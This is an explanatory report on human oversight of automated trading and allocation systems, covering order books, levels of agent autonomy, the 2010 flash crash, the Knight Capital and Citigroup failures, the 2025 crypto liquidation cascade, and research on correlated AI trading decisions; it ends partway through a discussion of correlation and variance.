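# Human oversight and audit trails for AI systems that trade in financial markets or allocate critical resources

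## How automated trading and automated allocation work

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of an order's timing, price, size or handling. Financial firms first used computers to replace paper, then to carry out orders that people had decided on. Many now leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members come from firms active in wholesale markets.

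Other programs help allocate critical resources, which are scarce goods that life, health or basic security depends on, such as electricity, donated organs, medical care and welfare benefits. Trading programs and organ-matching programs have little in common technically, but they raise the same two problems. Someone may need to step in before a bad decision takes effect, which requires human oversight. Someone may also need to work out afterwards how the decision was made, which requires an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which a reviewer can establish what happened, when and on whose authority. Both problems get harder as programs act faster and decide more on their own.

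### The order book

Most stock and futures exchanges use an order book, a running list of unfilled buy and sell orders sorted by price. A limit order names a price, for example "buy 200 shares at $9.99 or less". If nobody will sell at that price, the order waits in the book. A market order names no price and trades immediately against the best-priced orders in the book, whatever those prices are. Here is a small invented book for one company's shares.

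| Waiting order | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $10.04 | 500 |
| Offer to sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Offer to sell | $10.01 | 200 |
| Bid to buy | $9.99 | 200 |
| Bid to buy | $9.98 | 300 |
| Bid to buy | $9.95 | 400 |
| Bid to buy | $9.80 | 600 |

The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer, 2 cents here, is the spread. Suppose a pension fund sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. The exchange's computer fills the order starting with the highest bid. The first 200 shares sell at $9.99, the next 300 at $9.98, the next 400 at $9.95 and the last 100 at $9.80. The fund collects $9,952, an average of about $9.95 a share. But the latest price on everybody's screen is now $9.80, about 2 percent below the highest bid before the order, and the spread has widened from 2 cents to 21.

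The price fell because the order was larger than the demand waiting near the top of the book, not because anything about the company had changed. Liquidity is the ability to buy or sell a given amount quickly without moving the price much, and this book is liquid for 200 shares but not for 1,000. A limit order at $9.95 would have protected the fund from the worst price, but it would have sold only 900 shares and left the last 100 waiting in the book.

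In a busy market, many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that post both a bid and an offer and earn the spread between them. A market maker that buys 200 of these shares at $9.99 and sells them at $10.01 earns $4. If the price drops to $9.80 before it can sell, it is down $38, more than nine times that profit. So a market maker's program revises its quotes constantly, and when the risk looks too high it widens the spread or cancels its orders. Liquidity shown on the screen can therefore disappear before an incoming order arrives. Without the bids at $9.98 and $9.95, the pension fund's order sells 200 shares at $9.99 and 600 at $9.80, then runs out of buyers. Flash crashes, which are very fast, deep and largely temporary price falls not explained by news about value, often involve an order book that has thinned out in this way.

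Large sellers rarely send a whole order to the market at once. They give it to an execution algorithm, which might sell 100 shares, wait for new bids to appear, and sell 100 more. One common type is designed to match the day's volume-weighted average price, so it trades more when others are trading more.

### Three kinds of trading system

The simplest automated trader is a fixed-rule algorithm, for which people have written out every condition and response. For example, a rule might make the program cancel its offer on a share and post a higher one if the price of the index future rises and the share's price has not yet moved. The fastest of these programs react within millionths of a second, while a person needs about a quarter of a second just to see a change on a screen and press a key.

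When a model is trained on data, people choose the data and the goal, but a training procedure, not a person, derives the rule that connects them from past examples. FMSB places these techniques on a spectrum that starts with regressions and simple decision trees, which it counts as traditional methods because trading firms have used them for so long. Further along are deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a measure of success. The output is usually narrow, such as a forecast of the price a few seconds ahead, the chance that a client will accept a quote, or the venue likely to give the best result. Small models can produce it in well under a thousandth of a second, and larger ones take longer.

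An AI trading agent is a system built on a learned model, often a large language model, that reads information, decides on trades and can place orders itself. It makes a wider range of decisions than the other two. For example, someone could tell it in ordinary English to cut a portfolio's exposure to European banks before an interest-rate decision, and it would choose what to read, which holdings to sell and in what order. Mannix (2026), in *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*, writes that agents appeal to fund managers because they can analyse investments, risks and portfolio choices in quantities that people cannot. Agents are too slow to quote prices on a fast exchange, because a language model may need several seconds to work through a question and a long chain of steps can take minutes. They are still far quicker than an investment committee, and they can pass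 their orders to a fast execution algorithm.

A single system can combine these kinds. FMSB gives the example of a hypothetical currency dealer that streams prices to clients. Language models process news, central bank data and analysts' reports and turn them into signals about market mood. Statistical models combine those signals with live data to predict prices, measure the dealer's risk and estimate the cost of each trade. Pricing and execution algorithms, some of them tuned by reinforcement learning, then determine how, where and when to trade, subject to automatic checks on price, size and position before anything reaches the market. The language models cannot place orders, so they are not AI trading agents. The dealer keeps them several steps away from clients and trading venues because they are too slow.

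An agent does not have to use language. In another of FMSB's hypothetical cases, two dealers in the bonds of medium-sized companies each run a reinforcement learning agent that sets spreads, order sizes and quotes with little human input.

FMSB's practitioners most often described using AI to supply inputs, such as price and volume forecasts or liquidity estimates, to conventional software that deals with the market. Firms also use AI for support work away from the market, such as turning a client's chat message into a trade ticket. Some order routers use AI analytics to pick a venue or split a large order, and FMSB notes that many firms did this at scale well before the recent advances in AI. FMSB knew of no one using generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading. These findings date from February 2026 and are based on conversations with FMSB's own members, who would know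 what they run but have some interest in presenting a reassuring picture.

### Fast and slow allocation

Allocation systems also differ in speed, even more than trading systems do. An electricity grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current (50 cycles a second in Europe, 60 in North America) immediately starts to fall. Controllers at other power stations and at batteries detect the fall and raise their output within seconds, and the fastest batteries respond in less than one second. If that is not enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid.

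That last step is an allocation decision, because some people keep their power and others lose it. The relay applies a fixed rule, with blocks and trigger frequencies that engineers chose long before, so nobody in the control room decides at that moment who loses power. People do have time to make the grid's slower decisions, such as which plants should run tomorrow.

Surgeons generally need to transplant a donated heart within about four to six hours of removing it, while a kidney can often last a day or more. Typically, a program ranks the waiting patients by rules covering factors such as blood type, medical urgency, time on the list and distance, and a transplant team then accepts or declines the offer on a patient's behalf. The team has little time, but enough to look at the donor's records and make a phone call. The program is usually a fixed-rule algorithm, and if the rules are published,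 people can debate them in advance.

Benefit claims take days or weeks to decide. Software may test the claim against the eligibility rules, or a trained model may score it for the risk of error or fraud. In either case, an official can ask for a missing document before the agency acts, and the claimant can appeal afterwards. Delay can also harm claimants, who may have no other income, but the harm is seldom so great that there is no time for a person to read the file.

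People have to build their judgment into the relay's rule beforehand, but they can also judge the benefit claim at the moment of decision or later. Both situations occur together in financial markets. The pension fund may have debated its sale for a month, while the market maker's program cancelled its bid in a few microseconds.

### Degrees of autonomy

When a system has a human in the loop, none of its actions take effect until a person approves them. When it has a human on the loop, it acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Either arrangement can apply to a simple or a sophisticated system. A simple quoting algorithm has a human on the loop because no one could approve thousands of quotes a minute. An advanced language model that drafts trade ideas for a manager to accept or reject has a human in the loop, so it can do much less on its own.

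When FMSB, an industry body, says that trading systems do not operate with full autonomy, it means that traders supervise them and can step in, not that a trader has agreed to each order.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) provide a finer scale in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey of the industry, published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. The percentages below refer to those 105.

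| Degree of autonomy | What the agent may do | Firms using it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Inform or recommend, while a person decides | 80% |
| Action within set limits | Carry out actions under predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | Act alone on some matters, with human approval for others | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

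One firm can appear in several rows, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. The table covers agents of every sort, and the most common were office productivity tools and coding assistants, so the 46% is weak evidence about trading. For each sensitive task, such as placing trades, sending payments or deciding a customer's case, at most 9% of the firms had given it to an agent or planned to within a year, according to DIGIT.

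Other surveys give figures that seem to conflict with these. CIO Dive cites a June report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is well over half of all the firms, compared with the 2% in Britain with broad autonomy. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of autonomy. An agent that files routine paperwork under fixed rules is autonomous in a loose sense, and the British regulators would put it in the 46% row. A global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarised falls in between, with over half of firms experimenting with agents and around 21% beyond a pilot. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* suggests that the 21% were mostly financial technology companies whose products have regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in.

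JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the biggest trading houses, do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying a *Financial Times* article of 13 November. They do use AI for much of their other work. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reported in October that some of Citadel's investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that do research independently, though the firm wants its stock-pickers to use AI to challenge their ideas, not to form an investment thesis for them. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that large American banks had by July begun giving agents roles in trading, treasury and wealth management. Headlines about "AI traders" often confuse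 a role on a trading desk with authority to trade.

Traders think fully agentic trading is a long way off, though they have a stake in that forecast. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders expected the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. *FILS US 2026* (Barnes, 2026) reports that bond traders on a panel in Boston said their duties to clients have to govern how far they automate. Some employers see it differently: in *AI could shrink trader roles*, a Risk.net article, senior managers at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm identified hedging, managing risk positions and bond trading as ready for automation. One of them wondered about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager.

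The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, took a similar view to the traders of current use. In November it judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and it called for safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. The committee was more concerned about the trend. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) records that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how difficult they are to control, both individually and when several interact.

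## How flash crashes and other automated trading failures happen

A flash crash largely reverses within minutes or hours. Buyers withdraw for a few minutes without having learned anything new about the companies, and prices mostly recover when they return. An ordinary crash lasts longer because investors have learned something that makes them value shares less. American share prices, for example, fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, as banks' losses on mortgages came to light, and they stayed down for years.

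While the price is still falling, nobody knows whether it will recover. A trader who sees a 5 percent drop in four minutes may reasonably stop buying until the reason is clearer, which makes the drop worse. Some cases are hard to classify even afterwards. In 2013, prices fell after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to send a false alert about explosions at the White House. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, counts this as a flash crash, although traders were reacting to what looked like news.

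A flash crash is a pattern in prices. A mistyped order (a "fat-finger" error) or a software fault, in which a program does something its owner never intended, can set one off if the resulting orders are large compared with the order book. Either error can also nearly ruin a firm while the market as a whole barely moves. A flash crash can also happen without either error. On 6 May 2010, as far as anyone has shown, the main trading programs did what their owners had set them to do.

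### 6 May 2010, step by step

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their explanation of the May 6, 2010 flash crash almost five months later. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists that explanation alongside their preliminary findings, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main passages.

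Share prices had been sliding all day on bad economic and political news from Europe. Volatility was unusually high and liquidity was thinning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and it trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The company owned shares and sold the futures so that, if the index fell further, its gains on them would offset some of its losses on the shares.

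The company used an execution algorithm with one instruction, to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute. The instruction set no minimum price and no period over which to spread the sales, and the algorithm completed the order in about 20 minutes on 6 May. The regulators' staff noted that the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.

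At first, investors who wanted the contracts bought them. So did arbitrageurs, who at the same time sold the equivalent shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The arbitrageurs' trades spread the selling from the Chicago futures market to the stock market. High-frequency traders also bought, but they planned to hold the contracts for only seconds or minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had account-level records of every E-mini trade, found 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The sell order was more than twelve times what the two groups combined were willing to hold, and no E-mini trader had a formal duty to keep buying.

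By 2:41 the price was dropping steeply. The high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and competed with the fund's program for the remaining buyers. They also traded rapidly with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but their net holdings grew by only about 200, according to the regulators' findings reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The index future lost another 1.7 percent in those seconds. Orders to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

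At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of triggered sell orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points at once. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied, and by 2:55 the E-mini was back where it had been before the plunge.

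Many individual shares and funds were still falling. Small investors often leave their brokers stop-loss orders, which become sell orders when a price drops to a chosen level. The fall triggered large numbers of these orders when few genuine bids were left in the order books. Some of the sell orders traded against stub quotes, placeholder orders at absurd prices that market makers had posted without expecting them to be filled. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple's shares briefly changed hands at almost $100,000.

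Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but FOW reported that many other sales at badly depressed prices stood. An investor whose stop-loss order sold a $40 share for $15 got the share back, but one whose order sold at $17 lost more than half the share's value.

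### How trading volume fed the selling

A program that ties its sales to trading volume can speed up its selling even when no new buyers have appeared. A busy market can usually absorb more sales, but volume also counts contracts that fast traders resell to one another a second after buying them. Suppose the program sells 9% of recent volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, it sells 900. If fast traders then resell those 900 to one another, along with others they already hold, and volume doubles to 20,000, the program sells 1,800.

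The strength of the loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. As a simplified illustration, suppose that everyone else's trading stays at 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times, counting the program's own sale. The program's sales per minute, *S*, then settle where

*S* = 0.09 × (10,000 + *nS*).

If the buyers keep the contracts, *n* is 1 and the program sells about 990 a minute. It sells about 1,640 a minute when the contracts change hands five times, and about 3,210 when they change hands eight times. With twelve changes of hands, sales keep growing every minute until the order is complete or somebody stops it. Sales run away only with a great deal of reselling, but much less is enough to complete a large order far sooner than its owner expected.

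Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, described the same effect in his slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He wrote that the surge in volume made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. He also wrote that the fast traders softened the fall in the first minutes, when they were buying, and worsened it when they sold what they had bought.

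### The dispute over causes

In the official account, one large order executed without regard to price hit a market that was already volatile and thin. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected the day after the report came out. It pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, that the program executing the order made less than 5 percent of the sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

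All of this fits the official account better than CME Group suggested. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the low and the other 40,000 during the recovery, according to the staff's figures. The 5 percent figure may partly reflect the program's delay. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, a program that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume makes up only 4.5 percent of the current minute's. A share of total sales is also a poor measure of pressure on the price when so much of the total comes from fast traders swapping contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues instead counted only accounts that built up large positions over the day. As prices fell, the sellers among them sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought, which is close to the number the fund's program sold in the same minutes.

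CME Group's figures do show that the order's size alone was not enough to cause a crash. The program sold its last 40,000 contracts into a rising market, because buyers had returned by then. But CME Group also had an interest in defending its market and its customer, and its argument five years later was less convincing. CME Group (2015) stated that it and regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, although the regulators' staff had traced the triggering order to that market.

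High-frequency traders got much of the public blame. To test whether they had behaved differently that afternoon, Kirilenko and colleagues compared how these traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, while prices fell and on the three previous days. The relationship did not change significantly for high-frequency traders, but it did for the slower market makers.

On ordinary days, too, the fast traders did little to steady prices. They normally accounted for about a third of the trades that take an existing order from the book. Their share rose to 55 percent in the last 100 contracts traded before the best bid fell, then dropped to 15 percent at the new, lower price, so they tended to take the last orders at the better price just before it disappeared. The fast traders did not suddenly change their behaviour in the crash, but they may still have made the fall worse, because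 a strategy that normally does little harm can do much more when few orders are left in the book. The data covered only completed trades, so the researchers could not see which orders traders had cancelled.

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao had adapted a commercial trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at once, each at a different price. As the market moved, the program shifted them to stay at least three or four price steps above the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to buy.

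Sarao later admitted to the CFTC's allegations. On 6 May the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million, and made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book. Sarao agreed to pay more than $38 million and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. Sarao was sentenced to a year of home detention after spending four months in jail. The judge cited Sarao's "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

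The CFTC claimed that Sarao's spoofing contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which contributed to the conditions that led to the flash crash. Headlines often go further and present him as the man who caused it. Even the CFTC's narrower claim is open to question. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute or so before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the full order book millisecond by millisecond. They found that sell orders far from the best price built up in the hour before the crash, consistent with the spoofing. But across the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the book had almost no relationship to later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, and found that the official account fitted the data. They could not rule out that other traders' algorithms were reacting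 to the distant orders, because nobody outside those firms knew how the algorithms worked.

Two other explanations concern the connections between markets. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes research by Menkveld and Bart Yueshen on arbitrageurs, who normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same thing began to differ abnormally between trading venues, both between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 hardest-hit shares of the index. If arbitrage had stopped, a seller in one market could reach only the buyers in that market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices drifted apart first were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen's published paper, *The Flash Crash*, calls the evidence suggestive. Arbitrage may have failed because the market was already breaking down.

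In an analysis they called preliminary, Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades began reaching traders late at about the moment the crash started, and that the delay grew. When it reached 90 seconds, the system began marking the reports as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the prices on their screens, in which case the five-second pause contributed less to the recovery than it is credited with. Or the reports may have been late because trading was so heavy.

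The official account is still the best-supported explanation of what set off the crash, and the arbitrage findings help explain why there were so few buyers for the sell order. Sarao's part was probably small. How much the fast traders contributed remains uncertain because no one can test how the market would have behaved without them.

### Knight Capital: old code on one server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software installation. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the sequence of events.

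Knight's order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders that it sent to the exchanges. The router still contained a function named Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

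In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. No one checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders endlessly because it received no signal that the parent order was complete. If a customer had ordered 500 shares, the server would have filled the order almost at once and then kept trading on Knight's account. From 212 parent orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short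 $3.15 billion of other shares.

Knight lost about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some other investors paid too much and others got a bargain. The failure differed from the 2010 flash crash because it affected a limited group of stocks and Knight was buying some while selling others.

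People at Knight had several chances to catch the problem. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the position came from. Then the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

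### Citigroup: a typing error that an algorithm carried out

On 2 May 2022, software at Citigroup's London trading business passed on a trader's input error. The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. It was a public holiday in Britain, as Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs* notes, but other European exchanges were open.

The order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. The basket set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks. All 711 appeared in a single pop-up window that showed the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling through the rest. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) identifies the missing safeguard as a hard block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had. The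 London desk did have a $2 billion hard limit on each stock within a basket, which the bank later cut to $250 million.

According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of the basket and let $189 billion through to a selling algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the orders that reached the algorithm's system at $196 billion. Both agree that Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the rest. Several European share indices briefly moved sharply as it sold.

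The algorithm caused the damage but also limited it. It was designed to spread the order over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than one percent of what it had received when the trader noticed the mistake after about 15 minutes. A program designed to sell as fast as possible would have left much less time to intervene. The teams responsible for catching such errors missed this one. One team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about individual orders above $25 million.

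Four years earlier the same business had lost a smaller sum, $2.7 million, on a correct order. A client wanted to move a holding of 3,516,027 shares to Citigroup, so the bank had to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were above its size limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, into the closing auction. The purchase pushed the price up because there was no matching sale, and the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring software had not shown that the two orders belonged together, and it did not put large orders ahead of small ones.

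### October 2025: forced sales in crypto markets

The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 began after President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and investors sold risky assets of many kinds. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth, then recovered part of the loss within hours. Many smaller coins fell much further and rebounded more sharply. The first drop was an ordinary reaction to news, but what followed looked more like a flash crash.

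Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, can turn a fall in price into a chain of forced sales. A trader who deposits $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position in bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10 percent. To avoid being left with a debt, the exchange has its software sell the position slightly before that point, whatever the price and without asking the trader. If many traders have positions like this, and their forced sales push the price down by another 10 percentage points, someone who put up $2,000 for a $10,000 position, and could have survived the original fall, would be wiped out too. The sale of that position can then push the price down further and force more sales.

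The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded, across more than 1.6 million accounts. The total is probably too low, because Binance, the largest exchange, publishes at most one forced order per second for each contract. It measures the size of the positions, not the money traders lost. If the average position had been ten times its deposit, the deposits would have come to about $1.9 billion.

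Binance's own pricing made losses worse for some customers, who had used USDe, a token meant to stay close to one dollar, as collateral for their positions. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading much nearer to a dollar elsewhere, and Binance valued the collateral at its own market's price. It could therefore close customers' positions because the token had fallen on one exchange, even if their trades had not gone badly. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation, but said that the wider market had reached its low before the token fell. If that timing is right, the token's fall added to the losses but did not start the crash.

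Some exchanges also ran short of buyers for the positions they were closing. As a last resort, they used auto-deleveraging, which closes winning positions on the other side of the market. This hurt market makers who owned coins and had bet on a falling price to protect themselves. An exchange could close the profitable bet and leave them holding coins that were losing value, which gave them a good reason to stop quoting prices.

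Liquidation engines carried out the forced sales, while market makers' programs withdrew quotes. A liquidation engine is a fixed-rule algorithm that compares an account's value with a threshold and sells the account's positions when the value falls below it. It does not forecast, and it would have sold a position opened by telephone just as quickly as one opened by an AI trading agent. Some commentators blamed AI trading bots, but bots were involved only in the loose sense that programs made the sales and withdrew the quotes.

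The stronger claim would hold only if learned models had opened an unusually large share of the risky positions, or had sold before others because of something specific to how they worked. The exchanges' public data cannot settle this. Binance's feed gives the contract, direction, size and price of a forced order, but not who or what opened the position. Hyperliquid, another exchange, records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can follow an account from trade to trade, but the record does not show whether a language model, a simple script or a person controls the account. AI agents may have taken part, but the tariff news, the leverage and the exchanges' published rules explain the cascade without them.

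### What the failures share and where they differ

| Case | What started it | What made it larger | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | A large sale tied to trading volume | Fast traders resold contracts and other buyers withdrew | A five-second pause and the return of buyers, though the pause's role is disputed |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers | The program could not tell that orders were complete | Staff stopped the router after about 45 minutes |
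| Citigroup, 2022 | A trader's input error | No hard limit on the basket's total value | The trader cancelled after about 15 minutes |
| Crypto, October 2025 | Tariff news in a highly leveraged market | Forced sales lowered prices and triggered more forced sales | Buyers returned once much of the leverage was gone |

In each case, a program relied on a number that no longer meant what its designers had assumed. Waddell & Reed's algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. Knight's router treated an order as unfilled because the count of filled shares never reached it. Citigroup's algorithm assumed the trader wanted the amount on the order, and Binance's software valued a customer's collateral at a price from a market with hardly any buyers. A more intelligent program might have flagged some of these numbers, but so might a very simple check, such as comparing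 the orders that left Knight's router with those that had entered it.

The cases differ most in who could have stepped in. Knight and Citigroup each had full control over the malfunctioning program, and one well-informed employee could have stopped it. In 2010 and in October 2025, the harm came from many firms' programs reacting to one another. Waddell & Reed could have halted its own sales but could not have made anyone else buy. A crypto trader who saw the cascade coming could do little except sell before the others did.

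## Whether AI models make market crashes more likely

Central bankers worry that AI trading agents could make collective sell-offs like those of May 2010 and October 2025 more common. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that autonomous agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting the same way to the same signal, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). This could happen even if every agent worked as designed. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the same possibility in November, Business Quarter reported.

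The argument runs as follows.

1. Many traders come to use similar AI models.
2. Similar models react to the same information in the same way.
3. When they all sell at once, they sell more than buyers can absorb.
4. Crashes therefore become more likely as the use of AI spreads.

Correlated behaviour means different systems act the same way at the same time because they share data, design or reasoning. Suppose 100 funds each own 1,000 shares of a company, each fund has a 10 percent chance of selling them all on a given day, and buyers will take up to 20,000 shares without a steep fall in price. If the funds decide independently, about ten sell on a typical day, and more than 20 sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. If all 100 run copies of a model that always gives the same answer, then on about one day in ten they all try to sell, offering 100,000 shares, five times what buyers will take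 without a steep fall in price. Each fund still sells on about one day in ten, so examining a single fund would not reveal the difference.

Few traders yet use AI models in the way the argument assumes, and the largest trading houses do not let AI decide trades on its own. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank did not then see a systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

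People who place their own orders may also end up selling together if they ask similar chatbots for advice. Approving each trade themselves does not make their decisions independent of one another. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56 percent of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Among AI users, 37 percent used it for investment research and recommendations.

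Hall (2024) argued in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that AI trading systems could become more similar over time. Hall's example is "Val", a hypothetical neural network that looks for underpriced assets. If Val outperforms people, investors move their money to it and its imitators, and human traders leave the market. Once firms agree on the best way to build such a system, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different one. As more money goes into the same opportunities, profits shrink, and firms borrow more to keep their returns up.

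Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. It almost collapsed in 1998, after many banks and funds had adopted similar quantitative methods. The example also shows that crowding can occur without AI. Hall called the expected rise in correlation an intuition, and thought new models might make markets more diverse at first.

### How similarly the models decide

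When two traders buy a share because it is underpriced, they are acting alike for a good reason, and their purchases move the price towards the share's true value. A useful measure of correlated behaviour must exclude this kind of agreement. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven language models and 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between the price and the estimated true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

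For each model, the researchers then fitted a line that predicted its trades from the price gap alone, and subtracted the prediction from the model's actual trades. Suppose the line predicts that a model will buy 15 shares when the price is $10 too low, but the model buys only 8 in a scenario where the price has been falling. The remainder is −7. The correlation between two models' remainders is close to 1 if they rise and fall together across scenarios, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

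Among the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. This held whether the researchers measured capability by an exam of general knowledge and reasoning or by a public ranking based on people's votes, neither of which measures trading skill. A statistical model that used capability and whether the two models came from the same company explained 58 percent of the variation between pairs with the exam and 48 percent with the ranking. Capability was a strong predictor in both cases, but coming from the same company made no significant difference.

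Correlation matters because it limits how far mistakes cancel out. If *N* traders have remainders with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average remainder is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

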